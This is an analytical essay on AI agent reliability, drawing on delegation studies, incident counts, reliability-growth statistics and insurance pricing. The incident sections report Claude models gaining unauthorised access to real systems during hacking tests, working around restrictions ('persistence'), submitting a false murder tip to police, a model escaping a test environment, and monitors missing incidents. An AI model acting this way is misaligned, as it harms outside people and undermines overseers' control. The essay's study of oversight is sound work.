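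The rule assumes that users know the failure rate, pay for the failures themselves and care only about the average loss. A small firm that a single $50,000 loss would ruin should keep reviewing the agent's work even when the failure rate is well below 0.01%. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company needs to see about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Users will therefore delegate work with expensive failures more slowly than reliability improves, even if the gap is closing.

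The rule also assumes that a review catches every mistake in time. If it catches only half, it saves half as much, and the break-even failure rate for a $100 mistake doubles to 10%.

### What people let Claude do

Much of the public evidence on delegation comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It combines complete Claude Code sessions, mostly programming, with 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified the records because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading them.

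At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, the automatic approval rate overstates how much work people hand over without supervision. Experienced users may also interrupt more because their tasks are harder.

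The median agent turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the user base doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, the current scarcity of high-stakes delegation is weak evidence for a persistent tail of failures, because some of it comes from people being slow to delegate.

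Claude classified 73% of the actions by other companies' agents as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It tended to detect human involvement where there was none, so the true share was probably lower, although these companies may also review work at a stage Anthropic can't see. The two averages don't show how many of the irreversible actions ran unsupervised, which could be none or all of them.

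Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and many of the riskiest were probably security tests. We should expect this pattern whether a tail of failures persists or the gaps close smoothly, because at this early stage people would delegate low-risk work first in either case.

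### Approval without attention

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated classifier judges each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The share of actions that run without human approval will therefore jump that month, whether or not agents became more reliable.

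The approvals it replaced had often provided little oversight. Users accepted 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of Claude's plans, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

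The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users do, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product beats manual approval. But most approvals would be worth little even if the catch rate were much higher. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a review that costs $5 and might prevent a $100 mistake is worthwhile only if the agent fails more than 37% of the time. Users who stopped approving commands could have been rational without knowing anything about how reliable the agent was.

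The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands and let 116 through, compared with 910 under human approval. Replacing the person with the classifier therefore cut the number of dangerous commands that got through nearly eightfold, without any change in the model. Adding human approval as a second check would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed.

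People can still supervise agents while approving fewer of their actions. Adobe and Nuro run Claude Code with fewer approvals by default, but their engineers still review the finished changes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of software developers, describes oversight before a run, such as planning the work with the agent or listing commands it may never use.

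A better measure would separate whether people approve an agent's work from how closely they check it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers wearing eye-tracking glasses worked with an agent on six tasks, two of which contained a silent defect. The study recorded how carefully people thought they had checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect, none of which appears in permission logs. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

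### Delegation beyond programming

In office work, how much people delegate depends partly on the product they use. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated from 1 to 5 how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than Anthropic's chat and office products, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products but a single prompt in Claude Code. When both used Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, the gap was still 0.26 points.

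In the same study, conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third. People seem to stay more involved when the work is worth more, though a worker's wage is only a rough guide to how serious a mistake would be.

The trend in ordinary conversations has gone both ways. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. But Anthropic (2026) found that collaboration made up just over half of conversations that November, and the following edition (Anthropic, 2026) found that it had increased slightly by February. This may be partly because the people most inclined to delegate had moved to Claude Code.

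*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest picture of agents that companies build themselves. The team interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 practitioners whose systems were in production or pilot use. In 68% of these systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran for fewer than five. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about checking outputs, 74% said people checked them for correctness, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

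The interviewed teams restricted their agents as we would expect where failures have serious consequences. Some agents could only read data and write reports for an engineer. Others could make changes, but only in an isolated copy of the system until the changes had passed a set of rules. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and the only team that let its agent explore freely kept it in an isolated environment of this kind. Where teams used a model to grade outputs, they sent those it graded with low confidence to experts and also checked a random sample of those it graded with high confidence.

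Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice, which would fit a persistent tail of failures. But their data are from 2025, their respondents came largely from their own networks, and the agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the survey is more useful as a baseline. If repeating it in 2027 gave the same 68%, despite much better models, that would be considerable evidence for a tail.

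Anthropic builds AI models, yet in its 2025 internal study most staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Agents have since taken on far more of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they probably don't read it all, and many now build tools to monitor agents instead.

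### Agents with access to personal accounts

Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, act through their users' own accounts. Sign-up numbers measure only adoption, so to show how much people delegate, the companies would have to publish how often users let an agent send a message or spend money without asking first.

The break-even error rate is low here because confirming a purchase costs so little. If confirming takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $36 an hour, it costs ten cents. If a wrong $30 order can't be returned, skipping the confirmation saves money only when the agent gets fewer than one order in 300 wrong. If the order can be returned with $5 worth of trouble, the threshold is one in 50. But if the user is asleep when the agent asks, the order waits until morning, and avoiding that delay may be worth much more than ten cents.

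Purchases are a better indicator than messages because they have a price. Suppose users who confirm every order today allow $50 orders without confirmation next year and $1,000 orders the year after, while getting their money back stays equally easy. That would be evidence that the reliability gap is closing smoothly. Messages are harder to interpret because nobody can unsend an email to an employer, and few people could put a dollar figure on the harm from a bad one.

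### Utah's prescribing pilot as a delegation schedule

Utah has gone further than most users and written down how much evidence an AI needs before doctors stop checking every case. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health's AI begin issuing first prescriptions for acne, without an office visit. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI produces a treatment plan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages:

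| Stage | Physicians' checks | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Rest of the pilot |

To move up a stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. If the pilot reached 5,000 patients, about 4,050 (81%) would get a prescription that no doctor ever saw, apart from cases with an escalation or side effect. No patient has reached that point yet. Counting from the pilot's announcement on 5 October, sampling can't start before 28 December.

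The thresholds are too loose to establish high reliability. An AI that agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 2% to 11%, and a disagreement isn't always the AI's mistake. Zero serious events among 500 patients is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. If a physician's review costs $20, that record alone justifies skipping the review only when a serious event costs less than about $3,300.

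The state makes up for this by limiting what can go wrong. The AI prescribes only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). The company also bears more of the cost of its mistakes than it otherwise might, because the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) bars it from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service.

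Utah requires higher agreement where mistakes could be worse. Legion's AI handles prescription renewals and must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of mania or suicidal thoughts. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which a physician reviews afterwards. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month. The break-even rule would suggest allowing 1% disagreement instead of 5% if a mistake cost five times as much and review cost the same.

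Doctors' groups and campaigners object to the whole approach. An earlier pilot, run by Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then sample about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Public Citizen complains in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous." The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI must pass complicated or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one.

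Utah approved three more health pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). This is slight evidence that reliability gaps will close smoothly, since the state is at least planning to delegate a wider range of medical work. A pilot that passed every stage with riskier drugs would be much stronger evidence.

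### Other reasons to stop checking, or to continue

The cost of reviewing agents' work can change even if their reliability doesn't. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. If a review takes $5 of a person's time and also holds up $15 of other agents' work, it costs $20. Reviewing an action that could cause a $100 mistake is then worthwhile only if the failure rate is above 20%, rather than 5%. Competition may also push teams to stop approving every action, since teams that use Claude Code's automatic approvals complete about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic.

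Some companies also don't pay for all their mistakes. If customers bear nine-tenths of a $50,000 loss, the firm will skip a $5 review once the failure rate falls to 0.1%, instead of waiting for 0.01%. In the invented example, unsupervised work then starts about 20 months earlier under smooth closure and ten years earlier under a persistent tail.

Companies can also rearrange work so that mistakes matter less. Suppose accidentally deleting a database costs a company $50,000, and hourly backups cut that to $200. The break-even failure rate for a $5 review then rises from 0.01% to 2.5%, so the company can let an agent manage the database without review even though the agent fails as often as before. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Such changes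 can save supervision, but they aren't evidence that the tail of failures is shrinking. To use delegation as evidence, we need to compare tasks whose mistakes cost about the same to fix before and after the change.

The law can have the opposite effect. If a hospital has a doctor sign every prescription because the law requires it or because the hospital fears liability, the review rate stays at 100% however good the agent becomes, which looks like a persistent tail of failures.

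How often reviewers correct the agent helps separate these cases only if the company also measures how many mistakes they catch. Suppose reviewers change one result in 1,000. If they catch 90% of the mistakes the company plants to test them, the true failure rate is about 0.11%, and the company probably keeps reviewing a $100 task out of habit or because the law requires it. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the true rate is about 0.74%.

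### What to look for by the end of 2027

The most useful figure would be the share of irreversible actions that agents take with no human involved, which Anthropic could report by repeating its February study. If reliability gaps close smoothly, that share should be at least 27% by December 2027, the level Claude's classifications implied for all actions in early 2026, and irreversible actions should have grown from 0.8% of all actions to at least 2%. If fewer than 5% of irreversible actions run unsupervised by then, while most reversible ones do, that would point to a persistent tail of failures.

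If reliability gaps are closing smoothly, a repeat of Pan and colleagues' survey by the same date should find that fewer than a third of deployed agents stop for a person within ten steps, and that agents able to change live systems are also running for longer. A persistent tail of failures is more likely if more than half still stop within ten steps, or if only read-only and isolated agents run for longer.

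If reliability gaps close smoothly, we can expect at least one AI in Utah to have moved by December 2027 to having 10% or less of its cases reviewed, for a drug that can put a patient in hospital if prescribed wrongly. If a tail of failures persists, we can expect sampling to remain limited to low-risk treatments and renewals, or rare errors to send pilots that had passed the state's tests back to having a doctor approve every case.

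## Error and incident statistics from agents in use

Figures from real use in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence on whether agents' reliability gaps close smoothly or leave a persistent tail of failures, mainly because few of them relate failures to the amount of work in which they could have happened. Utah's pilots should provide that comparison by counting both an AI's mistakes and its patients. Figures of this kind should be the best evidence on the question, since real use includes the unusual requests and damaging accidents that test suites leave out.

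### What a failure count needs

Suppose a company's agent handled 100,000 refund requests last year and got 200 wrong, a failure rate of 0.2%. This year it handles a million and gets 1,000 wrong, a rate of 0.1%. The failure rate halved but incidents rose fivefold, so a list of incidents alone would make the better agent look much worse. Calculating the failure rate also requires *exposure*, the number of tasks or actions in which a failure could have occurred.

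Agent use is growing fast enough that incident counts hide most improvements in reliability. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold pace in early 2026. If agents' workload grew eightfold in a year, their failure rate would have to halve every four months to keep the number of incidents level. Revenue is only a rough guide to workload, because work grows faster than revenue when the price per task falls.

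Failure counts depend on what is counted as a failure. In a risk document from April 2026, Anthropic excludes harm from "honest mistakes" and covers actions that go against the principles it has written for Claude or are otherwise self-evidently undesirable. That scope would leave out an agent's error in misreading a currency and overpaying a shop's customer, which the shop would certainly count as a failure.

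Incident statistics should record the severity of failures as well as their frequency. In *It's time to be right*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, sorts defects by both measures. Frequent, trivial defects restrict an agent to work where sloppiness is acceptable, while rare, serious ones restrict it to experts who can find and repair the damage. He expects defect rates to limit the use of agents more than ability does, and he wants benchmarks to record how bad each failure was. He pictures the outcomes as a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with tails so heavy that the average of many draws never settles on a stable value. If agents' losses were anything like that, the average loss per task would mean little, and companies would do better to count failures separately by size.

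Failures also take time to find. Suppose an agent causes 12 incidents every month, and its owner finds a quarter of them in the month they happen and another quarter in each of the next three months. At the end of December, the owner's records show:

| Month | Incidents that happened | Incidents found by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| September | 12 | 12 |
| October | 12 | 9 |
| November | 12 | 6 |
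| December | 12 | 3 |

Incidents appear to have fallen by three-quarters since September, although nothing has changed. Counting each month's incidents after the same waiting time, such as 30 days, removes the apparent decline.

A failure rate is also hard to judge without the rate for people doing the same work. The Waymo record described earlier has nearly everything we need. It covers 270 million miles, an injury crash is a clear failure of known severity, and the crash rate can be compared with that of people driving on the same roads. Office work rarely has a human baseline, because many firms have never counted their clerks' mistakes.

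### How far a clean record goes

If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This *rule of three* holds because an agent with failure rate *f* has a (1 − f)^n chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure. When *f* is small, that chance is 5% at f ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So 300 tasks without a failure support 99% reliability, and 3,000 support 99.9%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a company that sees one needs about 4,700 tasks to support 99.9%.

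A firm that gives its agent 100 tasks a week can support a claim of 99% reliability after three weeks and 99.9% after about seven months. For 99.999% it would need 58 years. It will have replaced the model many times by then, and strictly speaking each new model starts with an empty record. In practice, only AI companies and large platforms can measure the higher levels of reliability, because they can pool results from many customers.

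The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure and that future work will resemble past work. If the checks catch only a share *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, 3,000 tasks with no detected failures support a reliability of only 99.3%.

### Code and customer service

Agent-written code has three common error statistics. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that a project accepts, the revert rate is the share of accepted changes that somebody later undoes, and the defect rate is the number of bugs per accepted change or per thousand lines. Merge rates are available first, but they depend on the reviewer's taste and on how easy the changes were. Revert rates take months to stabilize, and they don't count bugs that programmers fix with another change.

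In METR's comparison, maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed automatic tests. This gives a merge rate with a clear denominator, but the comparison ends at the reviewer's decision, so it can't show how many of the accepted fixes would have broken something later.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code while the engineer directed and reviewed it. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The increase is consistent with eight times as many bugs per engineer, if the defect rate per line has not changed since 2024, or with the same number of bugs, if that rate has fallen to one-eighth.

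Companies like to publicise the share of all customer service conversations that their agent finishes without a person, but that share isn't an error rate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 conversations, passes 2,000 to staff and gives a wrong answer in 400 of the rest. Its escalation rate is 20%, and its error rate on the conversations it kept is 5%. If the next model recognises that 300 of those 400 cases are too hard and passes them on too, the escalation rate rises to 23%, which looks worse, while the error rate falls to 1.3%. With either model, customers who give up in frustration may be counted as successes.

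### Incidents with and without denominators

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect individual cases, largely from press reports. They show what can go wrong, but they don't record how often agents are used, and the number of entries depends on what journalists find interesting. When Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in July 2025, the incident became one of the best-known agent failures, but without a count of the sessions that had no such failure, it can't be turned into a failure rate.

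Companies' own disclosures are better, but their denominators need careful interpretation. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

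According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

| Denominator | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 AISI runs with internet access | 9 runs | 21% |
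| 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's July search | 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 |
| 481 million transcripts in its wider scan | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |

Most of that spread comes from the denominators. The widest scan included many tests unrelated to hacking, along with training runs and the logs of helper agents. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model had both a hacking task and a live connection. AISI's 43 runs come closest to that, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%.

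None of the three is a rate for agents in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public models have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found that the safeguards on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July.

Other disclosures report incidents as a share of completions, the individual outputs of a model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task, though. At 0.01% each, 200 independent completions would give a 2% chance of at least one circumvention per task, so 99.99%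 reliability per completion could mean about 98% per task.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during the company's own tests and internal work, not in customers' use. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data it should not have, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behaviours are forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

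Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviours as significantly less severe than the unauthorised access it disclosed earlier. The best-documented case is consistent with that. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Lund (2026), *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", but they hadn't noticed the tip themselves. A mistake that doesn't harm anyone enough to provoke a complaint gets recorded only if the agent's owner looks for it. If Claude had filed one such tip a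 day, it would have filed about 70 more before Anthropic discovered the first.

The case also shows that whether a run counts as a failure depends on how failure is defined. Claude was told to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* (2026) treats the case as an agent doing what it was told and still causing trouble. Someone grading the run against the instructions might have passed it, although any detective would have counted it as a failure.

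We can't calculate an error rate from a collection of examples. For the false tip, we would need to know how many pages Claude visited that had a form it shouldn't submit, and how often it didn't submit it. One false tip in ten such pages would be alarming, while one in ten million would be better than 99.999% reliability. People submit false tips too, so the baseline would be the share of tips from the public that are invented.

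*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Such incidents should therefore become rarer in those tests whether or not Claude becomes more reliable. Anthropic is also trying to publish reports on its models' behaviour more often, which will put more incidents on the public record. The number of incidents disclosed in 2027 will reflect both policies, and possibly the changes Anthropic says it is making to Claude's training.

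### Reliability-growth curves

With exposure on record, we could borrow a method that engineers use when testing machines such as aircraft. They plot the total number of failures so far, *N*, against total exposure so far, *T*, and fit the curve

N = λT^b

Here λ sets the overall level and *b* sets how fast failures accumulate. If *b* = 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If *b* is below 1, each additional task is less likely to fail than the one before, because engineers are fixing what they find.

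The failure rate at any moment is the slope of this curve, λbT^(b−1). With b = 0.5, the rate halves each time exposure quadruples and falls tenfold each time exposure grows a hundredfold. The table shows how much exposure is needed for one more nine of reliability at several values of *b*, and how long that takes if total exposure grows eightfold a year.

| b | Growth in exposure for one more nine | Years at eightfold growth |
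|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 times | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2,200 times | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion times | 11 |

A steady *b* well below 1 is what smooth closure looks like, since the failure rate then falls by the same proportion each time exposure multiplies. Under a persistent tail, *b* drifts towards 1. Suppose an agent's ordinary failures follow N = T^0.5, and unusual requests add one failure in every 1,000 tasks that never becomes rarer:

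| Tasks so far | Ordinary failures | Failures on unusual requests | b measured at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.95 |

The tail is almost invisible at 10,000 tasks, but by a million it accounts for half of all failures so far, and the rise in *b* is large enough to see.

The method needs many failures because the margin of error on *b* is roughly 200% divided by the square root of *N*. The margin is about 20% with 100 failures and about 100% with four, so incidents as rare as Anthropic's four hacks are too few to fit a curve. Near misses are more common, and a company could plot the number of dangerous commands its classifier blocked per million actions. Blocked commands would indicate a tail only if they had the same causes as the failures that got through.

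Fitting a single curve also assumes that each new model is a large repair to the old one. Agents sometimes get worse at something after an update, so it would be sensible to mark model releases on the curve and check whether the slope changes there.

### Known causes and new ones

A company can also estimate how likely its next failure is to have a cause it hasn't seen before. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that this probability is about equal to the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures.

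Agents at two companies could each fail 200 times in 100,000 tasks but differ in how reliable they would become if every known cause were fixed. If ten causes have appeared only once at the first company, about 5% of its agent's future failures should have unfamiliar causes. If 120 causes have appeared only once at the second, that share should be about 60%. After both companies fixed every known cause, the first agent would still fail on about 0.01% of tasks and the second on about 0.12%. The first could therefore soon reach 99.99% reliability, while the second would remain below 99.9%.

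The share of failures with new causes becomes misleading once repairs begin. If a company fixes every known cause, all its remaining failures will have new causes, even if there are hardly any. The number of failures from new causes per million tasks is a better indicator. It should keep falling if the gap closes smoothly and level off if a tail persists.

Anthropic's incidents look like repeats of known problems on this test. The company attributes the unauthorised access to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. It had described milder forms of both in earlier safety documents. When it recreated the situation in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is some evidence that reliability gaps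 close smoothly, because developers seem able to reduce a cause of failure once they know it. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation results apply to real systems.

But knowing the causes didn't prevent the incidents. Anthropic's checks before release missed the problem, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no legitimate solution. Whether an incident counts as a repeat also depends on how broadly its cause is labeled. "Recklessness" is so broad that nearly any harmful action would count as a repeat, while a label as narrow as "attacked a company that shared its name with a fictional target" would make almost every incident new. The test is fair only if someone sets the list of causes before the failures come in. Even then, it would cover only past causes, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*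 (2026) warns that future incidents may have different ones.

### Under-reporting, harder work and helpful reviewers

Reported incidents surged in the summer and autumn of 2026, partly because companies started searching for them. Anthropic began its July investigation after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic's search missed it and it came to light only in August. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show the surge months after some of the failures occurred. In September OpenAI disclosed six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Fortune, but without a figure for total use, they are not evidence of a higher failure rate.

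Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. If a million transcripts contain ten incidents and a company reads a random 1% of them, it has a 90% chance of finding none. Automated monitors can read every transcript, but they may miss the worst cases. One new set of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

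An agent's overall failure rate can rise even as the agent improves, if it is given harder work. Suppose an agent fails 2% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and a tenth of its work is hard. Its overall failure rate is 2.8%. The next model halves both rates, but its owner gives it work that is half hard, so the overall rate rises to 3%. On the old mix it would have been 1.4%. Comparisons over time therefore have to hold the mix of tasks fixed. Otherwise, *b* could drift towards 1 while the agent improved at everything.

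Human review can make agents look more reliable than they are. If an agent gets 5% of its changes wrong and reviewers fix four-fifths of those, only 1% of its changes reach customers with errors. If a better model then gets 3% wrong and the company stops reviewing, the share that reaches customers with errors triples, even though the agent is more reliable. Figures from real use therefore usually measure the agent and its supervisors together, and they can change just because people delegate more.

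Reviewers can also dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that some of its staff had dismissed valid automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long. If reviewers did the same with warnings about an agent's actions, the statistics would leave out real failures. The habit would be strongest where most warnings are false and reviewers are used to dismissing them.

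### The disclosure that would help

An AI company could settle much of this by publishing quarterly figures for a few fixed kinds of work. For each kind, it would need to report the number of tasks, the number of failures at each level of severity, and the dates when each failure happened and was found. It should choose each failure's cause from a list drawn up in advance, and report how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch. Anthropic is well placed to go first, since it already scans hundreds of millions of transcripts and has promised clear criteria for what it reports and when.

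Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to publishing failure counts than it might seem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in METR's October assessment, saying the information could speed up other AI developers, but a count of failed refunds would hardly do that. Outside checks would help make the counts comparable, because a company that looks harder for failures will report more of them than a careless rival. METR (2025) planned to assess companies individually and combine the results into industry-wide reports, which would be a natural place to publish comparable failure rates. Insurers' claims data may also provide some of this information, but later.

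If exposure grows eightfold during 2027, a curve with b = 0.5 implies that the failure rate falls to about 35% of its starting level. The data would support smooth closure if, by December 2027, serious failures per million tasks had fallen to 40% or less of their level a year earlier, and failures from new causes had fallen about as fast. The comparison of serious failures requires a fixed mix of work and at least 100 serious failures counted in each year. The data would support a persistent tail if minor failures had fallen that far while serious ones were still at 75% or more of their earlier level, and failures from new causes had stayed roughly level.

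If no company publishes such figures, AISI could repeat its hacking exercise on late-2027 models, in a sealed copy of the internet. A drop from nine failures in 43 runs to none would be encouraging, but by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. To show 99.9% reliability, AISI would need 3,000 runs without a failure.

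## Insurance and liability terms for agent mistakes

Insurers lose money when they misjudge how often agents fail or how much those failures cost, so they have a strong reason to collect the figures that AI companies don't publish. If reliability gaps close smoothly, insurance against agents' mistakes should get cheaper and cover larger losses. If a tail of failures persists, insurers should keep excluding some losses and capping others. So far they have received so few claims that their terms mostly reflect how little they know, so the 2026 market is weak evidence for either outcome.

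### From losses to premiums

An insurer sets a premium by multiplying how often a loss happens by how much it costs, then dividing by its target loss ratio, the share of premiums it plans to pay out in claims. The rest of the premium covers its expenses and profit. If an agent causes one $20,000 loss in every 10,000 tasks, the expected loss is $2 a task. At a 60% loss ratio, the premium is $3.33 a task.

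A company that spends $5 reviewing each task could buy this cover instead and let the agent work alone. If the agent failed twice as often, the premium would be $6.67, so reviewing would be cheaper as long as reviewers caught the mistakes. Insurance also lets a small firm stop reviewing sooner if one large uninsured loss would ruin it.

In practice the insurer doesn't know the failure rate. If it has seen one loss in 10,000 tasks, the true rate could be nearly five times as high. Suppose it charges for the highest rate that its records leave plausible, at 95% confidence:

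| Tasks on record | Losses seen | Expected loss per task, at the highest plausible rate | Premium per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $9.49 | $15.81 |
| 100,000 | 10 | $3.39 | $5.65 |
| 1 million | 100 | $2.36 | $3.94 |

The agent is equally reliable in every row, yet the premium falls by three-quarters, so we should expect early premiums to fall under either view. A fall that continues after an insurer has seen about a hundred losses is much better evidence that agents are improving.

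Rare disasters are harder to price. Suppose the expected loss is still $2 a task, but routine mistakes cause only 50 cents of it, and the other $1.50 comes from a $15 million disaster that happens on average once in ten million tasks. After a million tasks, the insurer has a 90% chance of having seen no disaster, in which case it would estimate only a quarter of the true cost from its records. It can limit its payout to $1 million per loss, which cuts its expected cost from disasters to ten cents a task. An insurer that suspects a persistent tail will often lower this limit instead of raising its price.

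### How a policy divides a loss

A *deductible* is the part of each loss that the customer pays first. A *limit* is the most the insurer will pay, and a *sublimit* is a lower cap for one kind of loss. A policy might have a $5 million limit, a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 sublimit for AI. If an agent causes a $1 million loss, the customer pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $250,000, and the customer pays the remaining $700,000. Without the sublimit, the insurer would pay $950,000.

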